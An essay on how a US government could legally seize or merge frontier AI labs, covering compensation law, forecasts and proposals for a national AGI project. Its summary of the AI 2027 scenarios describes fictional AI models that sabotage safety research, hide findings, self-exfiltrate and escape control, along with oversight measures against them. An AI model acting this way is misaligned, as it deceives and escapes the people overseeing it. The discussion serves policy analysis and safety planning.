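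The other law, section 4882 of Title 10, is faster but requires a war or the imminent prospect of one. The U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* then allows the president to order "necessary products or materials" from any company able to make them. If the company refuses, or will not sell at a price the ordering department considers reasonable, he may take over any plant that makes military supplies or could readily be converted to make them. He need not notify Congress. The section does not define an imminent war, and a president in a serious confrontation with China could argue that one was near. Both plant-seizure laws were still in force in 2026, as were the National Emergencies Act, IEEPA and section 706.

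A government could argue that a data center is a plant and that an AI model is a military supply. Nobody has tested either claim in court. Title 10 fits better than the other law, since "necessary supplies" is broader than goods bought exclusively for the armed forces, and a commercial model has millions of civilian users. But Congress wrote both laws so that the military could get things it needed from companies that would not provide them. A takeover at a capability threshold would have nearly the opposite purpose, because the government would be trying to stop companies from producing or releasing something.

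A lab that accepted the order and delivered the model would also give the president no ground for seizing its plant, and it could continue developing its next model. To consolidate five labs this way, the government would need five orders and five refusals. It would then hold several separate plants and could operate each one only for the kind of production the law allows.

Truman had a requisition power that presidents now lack, under a title of the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act* summarizes that title as covering "materials, property, and facilities." Congress let it lapse on June 30, 1953, according to *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, Levin's (2025) testimony to a House subcommittee. The act still lets the president set priorities and allocate resources, which is a separate and disputed basis for action against AI labs.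 This power does not reach employees directly, because Congress excluded employment contracts from the priority power.

### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". Courts usually measure this by fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller at the time of the taking. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under this clause. If officials copied a lab's weights and left the original file in place, the government might therefore still owe a great deal, because much of the weights' value depends on no one else having them.

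The clause also applies when the government takes control only briefly and the owner keeps title. In 1943 the government seized coal mines to prevent a strike, and it kept the Pewee Coal Company's mines for more than five months. The company's managers ran them throughout, and the government later argued that it had seized them in name only. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court held that this was a real taking and let the company recover just over $2,200 for losses resulting from a federal wage ruling.

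The justices in the majority disagreed about why. Four of them, led by Black, thought a government that runs a business should bear its losses, as any private operator would. Justice Stanley Reed, who supplied the fifth vote, would have charged the government only for losses its own actions caused. The difference could matter a lot for an AI lab. Suppose a lab expected to lose $4 billion over six months. The government takes control, moves half the lab's compute from paying customers to its own research, and the loss comes to $6 billion. The government would owe all $6 billion on Black's view and $2 billion on Reed's. In either case, it might also owe rent for the use of the business.

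Permanent ownership would cost far more than temporary control. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that OpenAI was seeking new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion and that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to more than $2 trillion. At face value, the two companies would cost about $3.4 trillion, nearly half of what the federal government spends in a year. If a court set a fair rent at 10 percent of value a year, six months' control of both would cost about $170 billion. Neither valuation is a settled market price, since OpenAI's came from a funding negotiation and Anthropic's was a goal.

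Compensation at the market price would raise a different problem, because investors who expect a seizure will pay less for the shares. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the former lab engineer who writes as jhallard expects the price to fall before the government has seized any chips, as investors start to doubt that the company's intellectual property is secure. The government would then pay less because of a fear it had created.

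A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Let V be what the company would be worth if nobody expected a takeover, q the chance of a takeover, and k the share of the market price that investors expect to receive after delays, legal costs and disputes. The market price P is then an average of the two outcomes:

P = (1 − q)V + qkP, which gives P = V(1 − q) / (1 − qk)

If V is OpenAI's $1.4 trillion and investors expect to recover 80 percent of the market price, a 10 percent chance of takeover makes the shares worth $1.37 trillion in total. At 50 percent they are worth $1.17 trillion, and at 90 percent only $500 billion. In that last case, the owners expect to receive $400 billion in a takeover, even though the business has not changed. The price falls so steeply because it depends on the expected payment, which itself depends on the price. If investors were sure of receiving the full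 market price, k would be 1 and the price would stay at $1.4 trillion however likely the takeover became. The percentages are invented, but a credible early promise of full payment would probably do a lot to keep a lab's value from collapsing.

The Supreme Court partly addressed this problem in 1961, in a case about land for a federal dam. It said that a government may not push down the value of property by threatening to take it and then pay the reduced price. A judge would therefore try to estimate V. That is feasible for farmland, because similar farms outside the project area are still being sold. But all the frontier labs would face the same threat, so a judge would have no unaffected lab to compare them with.

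The government could also reply that the price had fallen because the company had built something too hazardous to sell, and that taxpayers should not pay for profits that no responsible government would have allowed. Before any takeover, Congress could strengthen this reply by banning the release of models above the threshold, since the government often owes nothing when a safety rule makes property less valuable. The owners would call the ban the first step of the taking. Billions of dollars would depend on which argument a court accepted, and the ruling might come years after the labs had merged.

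### What a president could take today

The table sets the things that consolidation would need against the existing powers that come closest.

| What consolidation needs | Closest existing power | What the president would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers and chips | Seizure of a plant whose owner refuses a military order | A power over owners who comply, or one designed for containing a danger |
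| Model weights | Possession of the plant that holds them | A clear right to the files, and to copies kept elsewhere |
| Training methods | Government use of patented inventions, with payment | A duty on the company to reveal unpatented secrets |
| Research staff | None | Any means beyond pay and persuasion |
| Network connections | Control of wire facilities in a war or threat of war | The same control in an ordinary emergency |
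| Ownership of the companies | Purchase from willing sellers, if Congress has provided the money | A power to force a sale or a merger |

Without new legislation, a president could do a fair amount to slow or isolate a lab. He could restrict its dealings with foreigners and, in a war or under a credible threat of one, cut its connections to the outside world. If a lab refused a valid order, he could temporarily occupy particular facilities and pay rent. He might also take a few servers during an attack without citing any statute, and rely on a judge's reluctance to interfere.

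It would take an act of Congress to bring several unwilling labs under lasting common direction, take ownership of them, or make them explain how they train their models. Justice William Douglas also argued in the steel case that only Congress could authorize a seizure, because only Congress could pay for one. Congress has since set up a permanent fund that pays court judgments against the United States, so a president could in theory seize the labs first and have the fund pay whatever compensation the courts later ordered. But a judgment of more than a trillion dollars would itself be a political crisis.

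Consolidation would be easier if the labs were willing. A president can legally ask companies to cooperate, and the Navy helped create RCA largely by persuasion. But companies that merged at the president's request would want protection from antitrust suits and from their own shareholders, and the government would want its conditions to be enforceable. In 1918, Congress took three months to settle the terms for the railroads, which were already running under federal control. If late consolidation is to work within days of a warning, Congress would have to pass a law setting such terms while the danger was still hypothetical.

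## The 2024 forecast of a government-led AGI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the labs would willingly join a government AGI project, which would leave Congress with less need to settle the terms of a merger in advance. In "The Project", a chapter of his long essay, he forecast that the government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Much of the later debate about merging the labs starts from that chapter, including work by people who think a merger would be a mistake. According to Fortune (2025), he wanted the essay to alert the American elite to AGI as the diplomat George Kennan's "Long Telegram" had alerted it to the Soviet Union.

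### Why the government would act late

Aschenbrenner based the timing of his forecast on the early weeks of Covid. In late February 2020 few officials took the disease seriously, although anyone could extrapolate the growth in cases. Within weeks the country had shut down, and Congress had approved spending worth more than a tenth of GDP. He expected AI to follow the same pattern. Predictions of AGI would persuade few people at first, but each generation of models would bear out more of them, until leading scientists, executives and officials agreed that AGI was close. A frightening demonstration would probably help, such as a model that showed novices how to make biological weapons or hacked critical systems unaided. The discovery that Chinese spies had penetrated the leading labs might also help.

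The trigger in this account is a change of opinion among powerful people. This requires no agreed test or legal threshold, but it makes the timing depend on politics. *Situational Awareness* predicts that the government will be "incredibly late and hamfisted", as it was at first with the atomic bomb. Gibbons (2026), however, argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

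Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would delay, but he did not recommend it. If a government project is inevitable, he wrote, "earlier seems better", because officials would need a couple of years to secure the labs, learn the subject and build a merged lab that works. If the government stepped in only at the very end, the secrets and weights would already have been stolen. Supporters of late consolidation can cite him for the claim that the state will eventually take charge, but he disagrees with them about timing.

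### Why the labs would agree

Aschenbrenner imagined a joint venture between the government, the labs and the big cloud companies, perhaps set up through defense contracts. The companies would work with the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work with the Pentagon, and he did not expect soldiers to occupy the labs. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would supply trillions of dollars, and he suggested that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials. Once the most dangerous period had passed, private companies would be free to develop civilian uses, as Boeing had used its experience with bombers to build airliners.

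He modeled the merger on safety commitments that the labs had made to the White House in 2023, also "voluntarily". But those commitments required little of the companies, whereas a merger would end their independence, and he says almost nothing about why rivals would accept that. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, lists some possible reasons from a forecasting workshop for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Participants suggested that companies might cooperate for money, legal protection or more say over safety precautions, or because they feared harsher measures later. One pointed to OpenAI's "merge and assist" clause, a promise to stop competing with a safety-minded project that is close to AGI and help it instead. Others thought that rivalry between the companies would make cooperation difficult.

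As long as presidents lack a clear power to force a merger, fear of harsher measures is a weaker reason for labs to agree to one than it seems. Their consent would probably depend on how credible they found the government's lesser threats, such as the loss of contracts, and on whether each lab expected its rivals to join.

### The argument from security

Aschenbrenner gives several reasons for wanting the state in charge. He does not want a chief executive to command what he expects to be the world's most powerful weapon, and he doubts that competing startups would slow down when a safety test gave an ambiguous result. He also thinks that only a government could prevent hostile states and terrorists from building their own superintelligence. But he considers security an almost sufficient reason by itself.

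Aschenbrenner claims that the labs protect their work so badly that China could steal their training methods and finished models. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further and calls it almost certain that China has already penetrated every frontier lab. Aschenbrenner then argues that no private company could defend itself against a state that had made stealing the weights its top priority. He says an adequate defense would require help from American intelligence agencies, along with strict vetting, constant monitoring, secure government workrooms, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and physical protection for data centers. The RAND finding on theft by foreign states supports this part of the argument.

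His conclusion that the government must therefore run a single project does not clearly follow. The government already imposes clearances and inspections on defense contractors that remain separate companies, and it could do the same for several labs. If spies are already inside the labs, a merger years from now will not recover what they have taken, so the security concern is a stronger reason to protect the labs today than to combine them at a threshold.

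### His dates and the record so far

Aschenbrenner expected shocking advances in 2025 or 2026, a somber mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027, and a government project underway between late 2026 and 2028. He expected superintelligence to follow by 2030.

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the essay with events up to May 21, 2026. Most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts he examined had come true, had gained support or were on course. Most of the political forecasts had not come true, or the opposite had happened. The labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, no coalition of democracies had formed, and export controls had loosened. The government also had not used the Defense Production Act for a government-led AGI project.

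In December 2026 the five American frontier labs were still competitors, and their September accord on reviewing their own systems fell well short of a joint venture. The forecast has not failed yet, since only the earliest date in its range has arrived. But Aschenbrenner expected frightening demonstrations to prompt the government to step in. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos because of its hacking skills came close to one of his examples, and it did not lead to a merger. Either officials need a bigger shock than he thought, or they respond to shocks in ways that leave the labs independent.

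### One project or several

In a 2024 Forethought note on a single Western AGI project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued that centralization was not inevitable. Rising training costs might reduce the number of labs, but not necessarily to one. For example, if selling AGI brought in $300 billion and training it cost $100 billion, two labs could split the revenue and each still make a profit. The government could also meet its security needs through contracts and partnerships. Hadshar and Davidson worried more that one lab would automate its own research and leave the others behind, but they thought the government could prevent this, for instance by making the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one.

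Hadshar and Davidson compared one AI project with several on racing, concentration of power and information security. They counted an arrangement as centralized only if a single project did all the pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Strict licensing of several labs would not count.

A single project would reduce racing between American labs, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside it might still compete, and regulation could restrain separate labs without a merger. Separate labs also have some reasons to compete on safety, such as publishing safety research to look responsible. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A country with a large lead can pause with less risk of being overtaken, so pooling American compute might make the race less dangerous by extending the lead. But China might respond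 with a merger of its own. If the United States is 12 months ahead, pooling saves it 6 months, and China's response saves China 8, the lead shrinks to 10 months. Bureaucracy might also slow a merged project, and the merger might provoke China to blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to support a pause.

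Power would be more concentrated under one project. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to detect wrongdoing such as a "secret loyalty", meaning a hidden bias in a model toward the interests of a small group. The project would also be closer to the president than any of several labs could be. Its founders could include checks, such as limits on lobbying or a duty to let other companies sell its models. But a future leader could drop these policies, whereas competition forces a company to keep selling good products.

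A merged project would have fewer information systems to secure and more money to secure them. It would also be a more attractive target, and it might not be small. In a discussion below their post, Davidson and Hadshar gave the example of three labs with 100 employees each becoming a government project with 1,000. They thought that spies would probably find one project harder to steal from than several, but would try harder to do it.

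Hadshar and Davidson concluded that nobody should be confident that centralizing would be good. Their best guess was that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They admitted that this depended partly on their estimate that the chance of disaster from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, was below 10 percent. Someone who thought that risk was much higher might accept a dangerous concentration of power to reduce it. They also thought that getting a good version of either system mattered more than choosing between them.

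### The strongest replies

One commenter compared building AGI to drawing balls from an urn that contains some misaligned systems. More labs means more draws, and if one bad draw can cause a catastrophe that many good draws cannot repair, the world should draw as few as possible. Davidson and Hadshar answered that more projects also means more attempts at making AI safe. Davidson would rather have five projects, two of which had solved the problem, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The commenter doubted that a lab with a solution would share it with its competitors, which would leave the other three projects dangerous. Davidson later said he had become more worried about racing. He thought two projects were probably still better than one, and also better than six.

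The same commenter used invented numbers to illustrate the risk of theft. If a hacker has a 50 percent chance of stealing from a merged project, splitting the same effort across three separate labs might lower the chance at each to 33 percent. The chance of at least one success would still be 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 percent, so spreading attacks over several targets may not be enough to protect them all. The authors replied that what matters is whether security is good enough. They expected the government to be able to bring two to five projects up to the second-highest level, and perhaps the highest, on a common five-level security scale.

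Another commenter thought the main effect of centralization would be to slow progress a great deal, and that the post had missed this. Davidson and Hadshar had treated delay as a drawback because it would shrink the lead over China, but someone who thinks researchers need more time to make AI safe would welcome it. Davidson called that view reasonable but preferred to choose when to slow down instead of relying on bureaucracy to do it.

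### Centralizing only pre-training

Davidson's own compromise would centralize as little as possible. A single national project would do all the pre-training and test the results for catastrophic risks. More than five private companies would then adapt the models, build products and sell access. The project could not sell AI services, lobby politicians or use its models to influence public opinion. The companies would compete for customers, but only the project could increase pre-training compute.

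The design would suit late consolidation in some ways. The government would need the labs' largest clusters and pre-training teams but could leave their sales businesses alone, which should make the merger quicker and the compensation smaller. However, the project would hold the most capable base models before anyone else, and Davidson conceded that more work was needed to see whether anyone could reliably restrict its power. Labs have also made large gains by training models further after pre-training, so a company could push an approved model over the threshold unless the project's tests anticipated those gains.

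### How late timing changes the comparison

Much of Hadshar and Davidson's reasoning applies to late consolidation, though they did not analyze it separately. They thought that racing would do the most damage between the arrival of human-level AI and superintelligence, when a pause would be most valuable. A merger at the start of that period would remove domestic competition when it would be most harmful. But if officials recognized the threshold six months late, the labs would race through much of the period the merger was meant to make safer.

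The effect on China is less clear. A late merger would give Beijing less time to copy it, but would also come when both governments understood the stakes. Chinese leaders might see it as preparation for military dominance and respond with sabotage or a blockade. An earlier merger would probably cause less alarm but give China longer to catch up.

Consolidating late also makes it simpler to compare the security of a merged project with that of separate labs. Davidson and Hadshar had compared the two at the same date, and one commenter objected that the merged project might have more capable and therefore more tempting models. The commenter suggested comparing them at the same level of capability, where a merged project should be more secure. Late consolidation sets that level, because the merger happens at a capability threshold. Davidson and Hadshar replied that even at equal capability,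 China would try harder to steal from a merged project, because the merger would show how much the US government valued AGI. The merger would also carry its own risk, as staff from five companies got access to one another's secrets and connected systems that had never worked together.

Concentration of power would probably be a worse problem in a late project than in an early one. An early project would have time to set up courts of appeal, inspectors and rules for selling access while its models were still fairly weak, whereas a late one would start with dangerous models and a nervous government. One commenter opposed any project launched soon, expecting President Trump to appoint leaders who ignored the dangers. But people who design a trigger years in advance cannot know who will be president when it fires. Hadshar and Davidson agreed that if centralization were certain, people should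 start working on a good version sooner. Congress could do some of that work, such as writing the project's charter, without merging any companies.

### What the forecasters were asked

Anderson-Samways and Delaney set out to estimate how likely forecasts like Aschenbrenner's were to come true. They invited 26 people from their list of 82 candidates, and 11 took part in a three-hour online workshop. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy, with experience that included the Pentagon, the CIA, a national laboratory and two AI companies.

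The workshop followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Participants first made their own forecasts and explained them. They then read one another's pseudonymous explanations, looked at historical data, discussed their disagreements and forecast again. The method does not require consensus. The organizers averaged the final answers.

The question concerned an AI system called AIR-10, which would make leading teams of AI researchers ten times as productive at improving algorithms and model designs. In an ideal test, some teams would work for ten weeks without modern AI and others for one week with AIR-10, and judges would compare the results without knowing which was which. The organizers counted a project as government-led only if the government decided when development started and stopped and also acquired the finished model. Every estimate below assumes that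 someone in the United States builds the first AIR-10 by the end of 2035.

| Average estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 34% | A government-led project builds and acquires the first AIR-10 |
| 14% | The government does so by coordinating two or more labs in one project |
| 9% | It does so through a contract that a single private lab accepts willingly |
| 4% | A government lab does all the work |
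| 4% | A private lab starts the work and a government lab takes it over and finishes it |
| 3% | The government legally compels a single private lab to build the system |
| 46% | The Pentagon or an intelligence agency has primary control, if the project is government-led |

The five routes in the middle add up to the 34 percent. The 46 percent is conditional on that 34 percent outcome, so the workshop put the overall chance of a first AIR-10 under military or intelligence control at about 16 percent (0.34 × 0.46). The 3 percent covers only the use of a law such as the Defense Production Act to make one company build AIR-10. It excludes orders that compel a company to share, restrict or hand over a model it has already built.

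Participants were very unsure. Each gave a range that they were 90 percent confident would contain the answer of an ideal forecaster with all the available information. On average, these ranges ran from 11 to 61 percent. The experts' estimates averaged 40 percent and the professional forecasters' averaged 28 percent. Few participants changed their minds as a result of the discussion.

The organizers sorted 35 American innovations into five overlapping groups and checked how many came from government-led projects. The share was 78 percent for megaprojects, 63 percent for ambitious scientific and engineering projects, 57 percent for technologies with both civilian and harmful uses, 40 percent for general-purpose technologies and 23 percent for past AI systems. A simple statistical model that weighted the groups equally put the chance for AIR-10 at 59 percent. Eight of the eleven participants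 raised their estimates after seeing the data, but their final estimates were still well below 59 percent. Several thought that AIR-10 might arrive before the government had organized a project, or that officials would prefer to leave development to companies. Private companies have led recent AI development, which makes the older cases less informative, so a forecast somewhat below 59 percent seems right.

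The 14 percent is the most relevant estimate for late consolidation, but it could be too high or too low. It includes loose consortiums in which the labs stay separate companies, but not cases where a government waits for a lab to finish AIR-10 and then takes the model, which three participants considered more likely than a government-led project. It therefore excludes mergers triggered by AIR-10 or by a higher threshold, and some participants expected officials to care more about later systems. The workshop gave no estimate for either kind of merger.

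### The case that a national project is too dangerous

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that the government may well start a national project and that it should not. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they list seven ways for such a project to fail:

1. China overtakes the United States.
2. Terrorists or hostile states obtain dangerous models.
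3. The race leads to war.
4. Chips or software prove inadequate.
5. The project builds AI that its makers cannot control.
6. Even superintelligence does not bring decisive military superiority, perhaps because it cannot defeat nuclear deterrence.
7. Someone uses the project to seize power, or leaders cannot agree on how to use it.

Any one of these seven failures would defeat the project's purpose, and several could be catastrophic. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of happening, the project would have about a 48 percent chance (0.9⁷) of avoiding them all. The real risks are not independent, and 10 percent is only an illustration, but a plan that has to avoid seven failures can easily be riskier than the chance of any single one suggests.

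Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as low under a national project, because fewer people would have access to dangerous models. They rate the risks of losing control of AI, of war and of permanent authoritarian rule as high. In a system of lightly regulated companies, they rate loss of control and misuse as high risks, and war and permanent authoritarian rule as moderate ones. A country that consolidated only at the capability threshold would face the risks of lightly regulated companies before it and those of a national project afterward.

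They object mainly to a project that races toward superintelligence. They acknowledge that fewer developers would make it easier to stop AI development at home, and that a national project could work on enforcing a halt instead if it found its own strategy too dangerous. A merger meant to stop training above the threshold would avoid much of their criticism. It would still have to persuade China that it had stopped, and resist pressure to resume when China's models improved.

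### Wide ownership as an alternative

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests keeping AGI in private hands but spreading its ownership around the world. Investors everywhere, including foreign governments, could buy shares in the leading AI companies. The United States would regulate those companies and promise not to nationalize them. Rival powers would then have a stake in the companies' success and somewhat less reason to race or sabotage them. Rich and politically connected shareholders would help defend the companies against seizure.

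He argues that a nationalized project would be less representative than it sounds, because it would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live outside the United States. He puts equal ownership by all Americans and nobody else at 0.96 on the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything. World stock ownership is slightly more equal, at about 0.90 to 0.92. The comparison favors his model only if a global distribution is the right standard. An American voter might reasonably prefer a project in which every citizen has a vote to a company in which the richest investors hold most of the votes.

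Bostrom's model allows consolidation. In one version, the government licenses only one company, waives antitrust law and lets it absorb its competitors. Any one foreign country might own up to about 20 percent of the company. The Radio Corporation of America was a more nationalistic version of the idea because it applied the same limit to all foreigners combined. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company would be better than several.

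Late consolidation conflicts with the promise not to nationalize. Bostrom wants to make expropriation as difficult as possible through laws, treaties and data centers abroad. He even considers giving a group of countries electronic keys, so that enough of them together could shut down American data centers if the US government broke that promise. Each of these measures would also obstruct a justified takeover at a dangerous threshold. But if the government openly keeps the option of a takeover, investors and foreign powers have less reason to trust it, which weakens the calming effect Bostrom hopes for.

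Congress could try to have both by guaranteeing that shareholders would keep their stakes, or be paid in full, if a merger became necessary. That would protect investors' money but do less to reassure China, which would care more about who controlled the models. Bostrom also concedes that ordinary regulation may be too slow if AI improves very quickly, and that the government might then need officials inside the company or a formal partnership with it. At that point his model would come close to the joint venture that Aschenbrenner predicted, though with foreign shareholders and a stronger promise to respect their property.

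## The AI 2027 scenario of a forced merger

Aschenbrenner said little about how rival labs would merge. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes such a merger month by month. It follows a fictional Chinese lab, DeepCent, and a fictional American lab, OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its domestic rivals. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It has two endings, and the government merges the American labs in only one.

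### From the first briefing to the merger

In February 2027, OpenBrain shows its new model, Agent-2, to the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the government's AI Safety Institute. Agent-2 is only a little worse than the best human hackers, and thousands of copies can work at once. OpenBrain's safety team has also found that the model might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. A staff memo gives the president options that include full nationalization. His advisers from the tech industry argue against a takeover, so he only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's Pentagon contract. Soon afterward, China steals the model.

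Agent-2 would probably cross most thresholds for hacking, and later models cross others. In July, outside evaluators retrain a small version of Agent-3 on public data about biological weapons and find it alarmingly good at guiding amateurs. OpenBrain releases this version anyway, relying on its safeguards against misuse. Rival labs realize they are losing and lobby for rules to slow OpenBrain down, but the president takes OpenBrain's side.

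By August, OpenBrain's algorithms are improving 25 times as fast as they would without AI. Defense officials fear that a country six months behind in AI could be defenseless against cyberattacks, or that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. A smaller group worries that a model might escape and ally itself with an enemy. The White House draws up a contingency plan in case China threatens America's lead. Under the plan, the government would use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to take the trailing labs' data centers and give them to OpenBrain.

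In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned and is sabotaging safety research. In October, someone leaks their memo about the findings to the New York Times. The White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea after employees protest. The committee then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the scenario has a different ending for each outcome.

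In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 for caution, and OpenBrain goes back to weaker models while DeepCent catches up. In November, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the top five trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 percent to 50 percent. The United States has 70 percent, but the other 20 percentage points are in small clusters, serve critical applications, or are too hard to gather and secure. DeepCent can draw on about 10 percent, so OpenBrain's advantage grows from twofold to fivefold.

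The shrinking lead over China triggers the merger. Officials have known for nine months that OpenBrain's models are dangerous without merging the labs in response.

### What the merger contributes

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible continuation. They then wrote the slowdown ending by asking how humans would most likely keep control from the same starting point. They present *AI 2027* as a forecast, not a recommendation. They think slowing down is better than racing, but they reject many of the choices in both endings. The merger appears in the slowdown ending, which they found more hopeful but less plausible, and it succeeds there because they wrote it that way. The scenario is still useful for working out which steps depend on which.

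| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's vote | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down |
| Safety researchers | About 10, all insiders | Several dozen outsiders join in October, and hundreds more people by January |
| Technical approach | Quick fixes, then a stronger successor | A weaker model whose reasoning people can read |
| Rival American labs | No merger | Five projects shut down |
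| Result | AI kills almost everyone in 2030 | Humans keep control, with power in the hands of a small committee |

OpenBrain exposes Agent-4 in October and builds its replacement, Safer-1, before the merger, and it needs none of its rivals' data centers for either step. To expose Agent-4, OpenBrain cuts the channel through which copies of the model share memories and brings in outside experts, who question isolated copies about their past research. The copies contradict one another, which helps convince OpenBrain's leaders that Agent-4 has been hiding its discoveries. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it reasons in English, so researchers can notice if it starts to plot.

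The merger offsets the slowdown from this caution. Safer-1 speeds up AI research only about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and by December DeepCent's models are as good as OpenBrain's. The extra compute from the merger then helps OpenBrain pull ahead again. In February 2028, its best model speeds up research 200-fold and DeepCent's 150-fold. That lead is modest for a lab with five times the compute, and American cyberattacks on DeepCent probably account for part of it.

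In the race ending, OpenBrain never slows down, and it stays ahead of DeepCent without a merger. If the government had merged the labs, Agent-4 and its successor would have had more compute, and the disaster might have come sooner. In this scenario, consolidation improves safety only if the merged project uses its lead to proceed carefully.

The merger may help in two smaller ways. Much of the trailing companies' staff moves to OpenBrain, and some of the hundreds of safety researchers who join by January probably come from those companies. The rival executives also get seats on the committee, which grows to 10 to 20 members. Every member can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the models, which makes it harder for any member to use a model to plot against the others.

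But the committee as a whole ends up with enormous power. In AI 2027, a few people in the new leadership fantasize about taking over the world, and the scenario's own summary calls the last stage of this ending a "committee takeover". The ending turns out well largely because the committee chooses to use its power generously.

### A closer race and later revisions

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is so far ahead that it is easy to decide which lab should absorb the others. In a variant scenario from 2026, whose events Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland helped choose, the rivals Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph are only one month behind OpenBrain. That gap is closer to the actual industry, where several labs were competing for the lead by 2026.

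The variant includes a voluntary merger as well as a forced one. A NeuroMorph model removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. Congress then requires the labs to give the Department of Energy their model weights for testing. In October 2027, after the memo about Agent-4 leaks, NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, and its shareholders receive 40 percent of the combined company. The government has the Elaris model and Agent-4 test each other. The results are ambiguous, but officials conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, and the president orders OpenBrain to shut it down.

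In November, the United States falls behind China, and the president decides to consolidate the labs under the Defense Production Act. He has to choose which lab will survive, and he picks Elaris because its model looks more trustworthy. OpenBrain, previously the leading lab, has to sell most of its compute to a competitor. If the test results had been misleading, he would have given that compute to the more dangerous model.

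The merger also comes too late. Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal its weights, and it soon spreads copies of itself around the world that the merged lab cannot recall. The United States eventually accepts a deal that gives Agent-4 and a Chinese model three quarters of the resources in space. The variant also assumes that alignment is slightly easier and the government somewhat more competent than in the original, so the closer race does not explain every difference between the two stories.

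The *AI 2027* team has revised its dates several times. When it published the scenario, 2027 was its most likely year for AGI, but its median estimates were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted, and they raised that figure to 75 percent in July. By November they thought events might be running ahead of the scenario. METR, an organization that tests AI models, had estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR was right, the speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress.

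*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. This is quite different from the forced American merger in *AI 2027*. In the new scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if the governments do not act.

### What a merged project would need on its first day

In the slowdown ending, the committee works out many of its rules after taking control of the merged lab. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI want such rules in place well before they are needed. Their report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists. Hastings-Woodhouse also designed safeguards for a centralized project, though she takes no position on whether the government should start one.

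The Harrises are most worried about physical security. They toured a data center with former special forces soldiers, who thought that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable the $2 billion site. The site's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months. Some versions of the attack would be cheap to prevent, but other weaknesses are harder to fix. One Taiwanese company makes 70 percent of the chips that monitor servers, and an attacker who controlled such a chip would have privileged access to the server. Most transformer substations contain Chinese parts that could serve as a back door for sabotage. Replacing these suppliers would take years. The Harrises redacted many details and kept most of their sources anonymous, so outsiders cannot easily check their evidence.

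The Harrises conclude that nobody can retrofit existing data centers to keep China out, so a national project would need a new one with security built in from the start. This is a serious problem for late consolidation, because a government that waits for a threshold would inherit data centers that companies built for commercial use. Linking them might create a further weakness, since intelligence specialists told the Harrises that connections between distant sites would be too vulnerable even over dedicated cables. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, OpenBrain absorbs its rivals' compute and has extreme security in place within about a month. The government could reduce this problem by building a secure site now, before it decides whether to merge the companies.

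The Harrises start from the rules for nuclear weapons when designing the chain of command. The project's designers would decide in advance which decisions a few operators could make quickly and which would need several independent approvals or the approval of someone who answers to voters. AI needs additional rules because a launch officer has only a few options, whereas a user can ask a model for almost anything. The Harrises suggest checking the instructions people give to the most dangerous models, and they say nobody should use a highly persuasive model alone.

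The overseers would need their own sources of information. Dozens of people in labs and government complained to the Harrises that company policy teams filter what officials hear. The Harrises therefore want overseers to talk to researchers directly and constantly. Hastings-Woodhouse would add an emergency channel modeled on CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. Staff could take less urgent concerns to a review panel through a representative, so their managers would not know who had complained.

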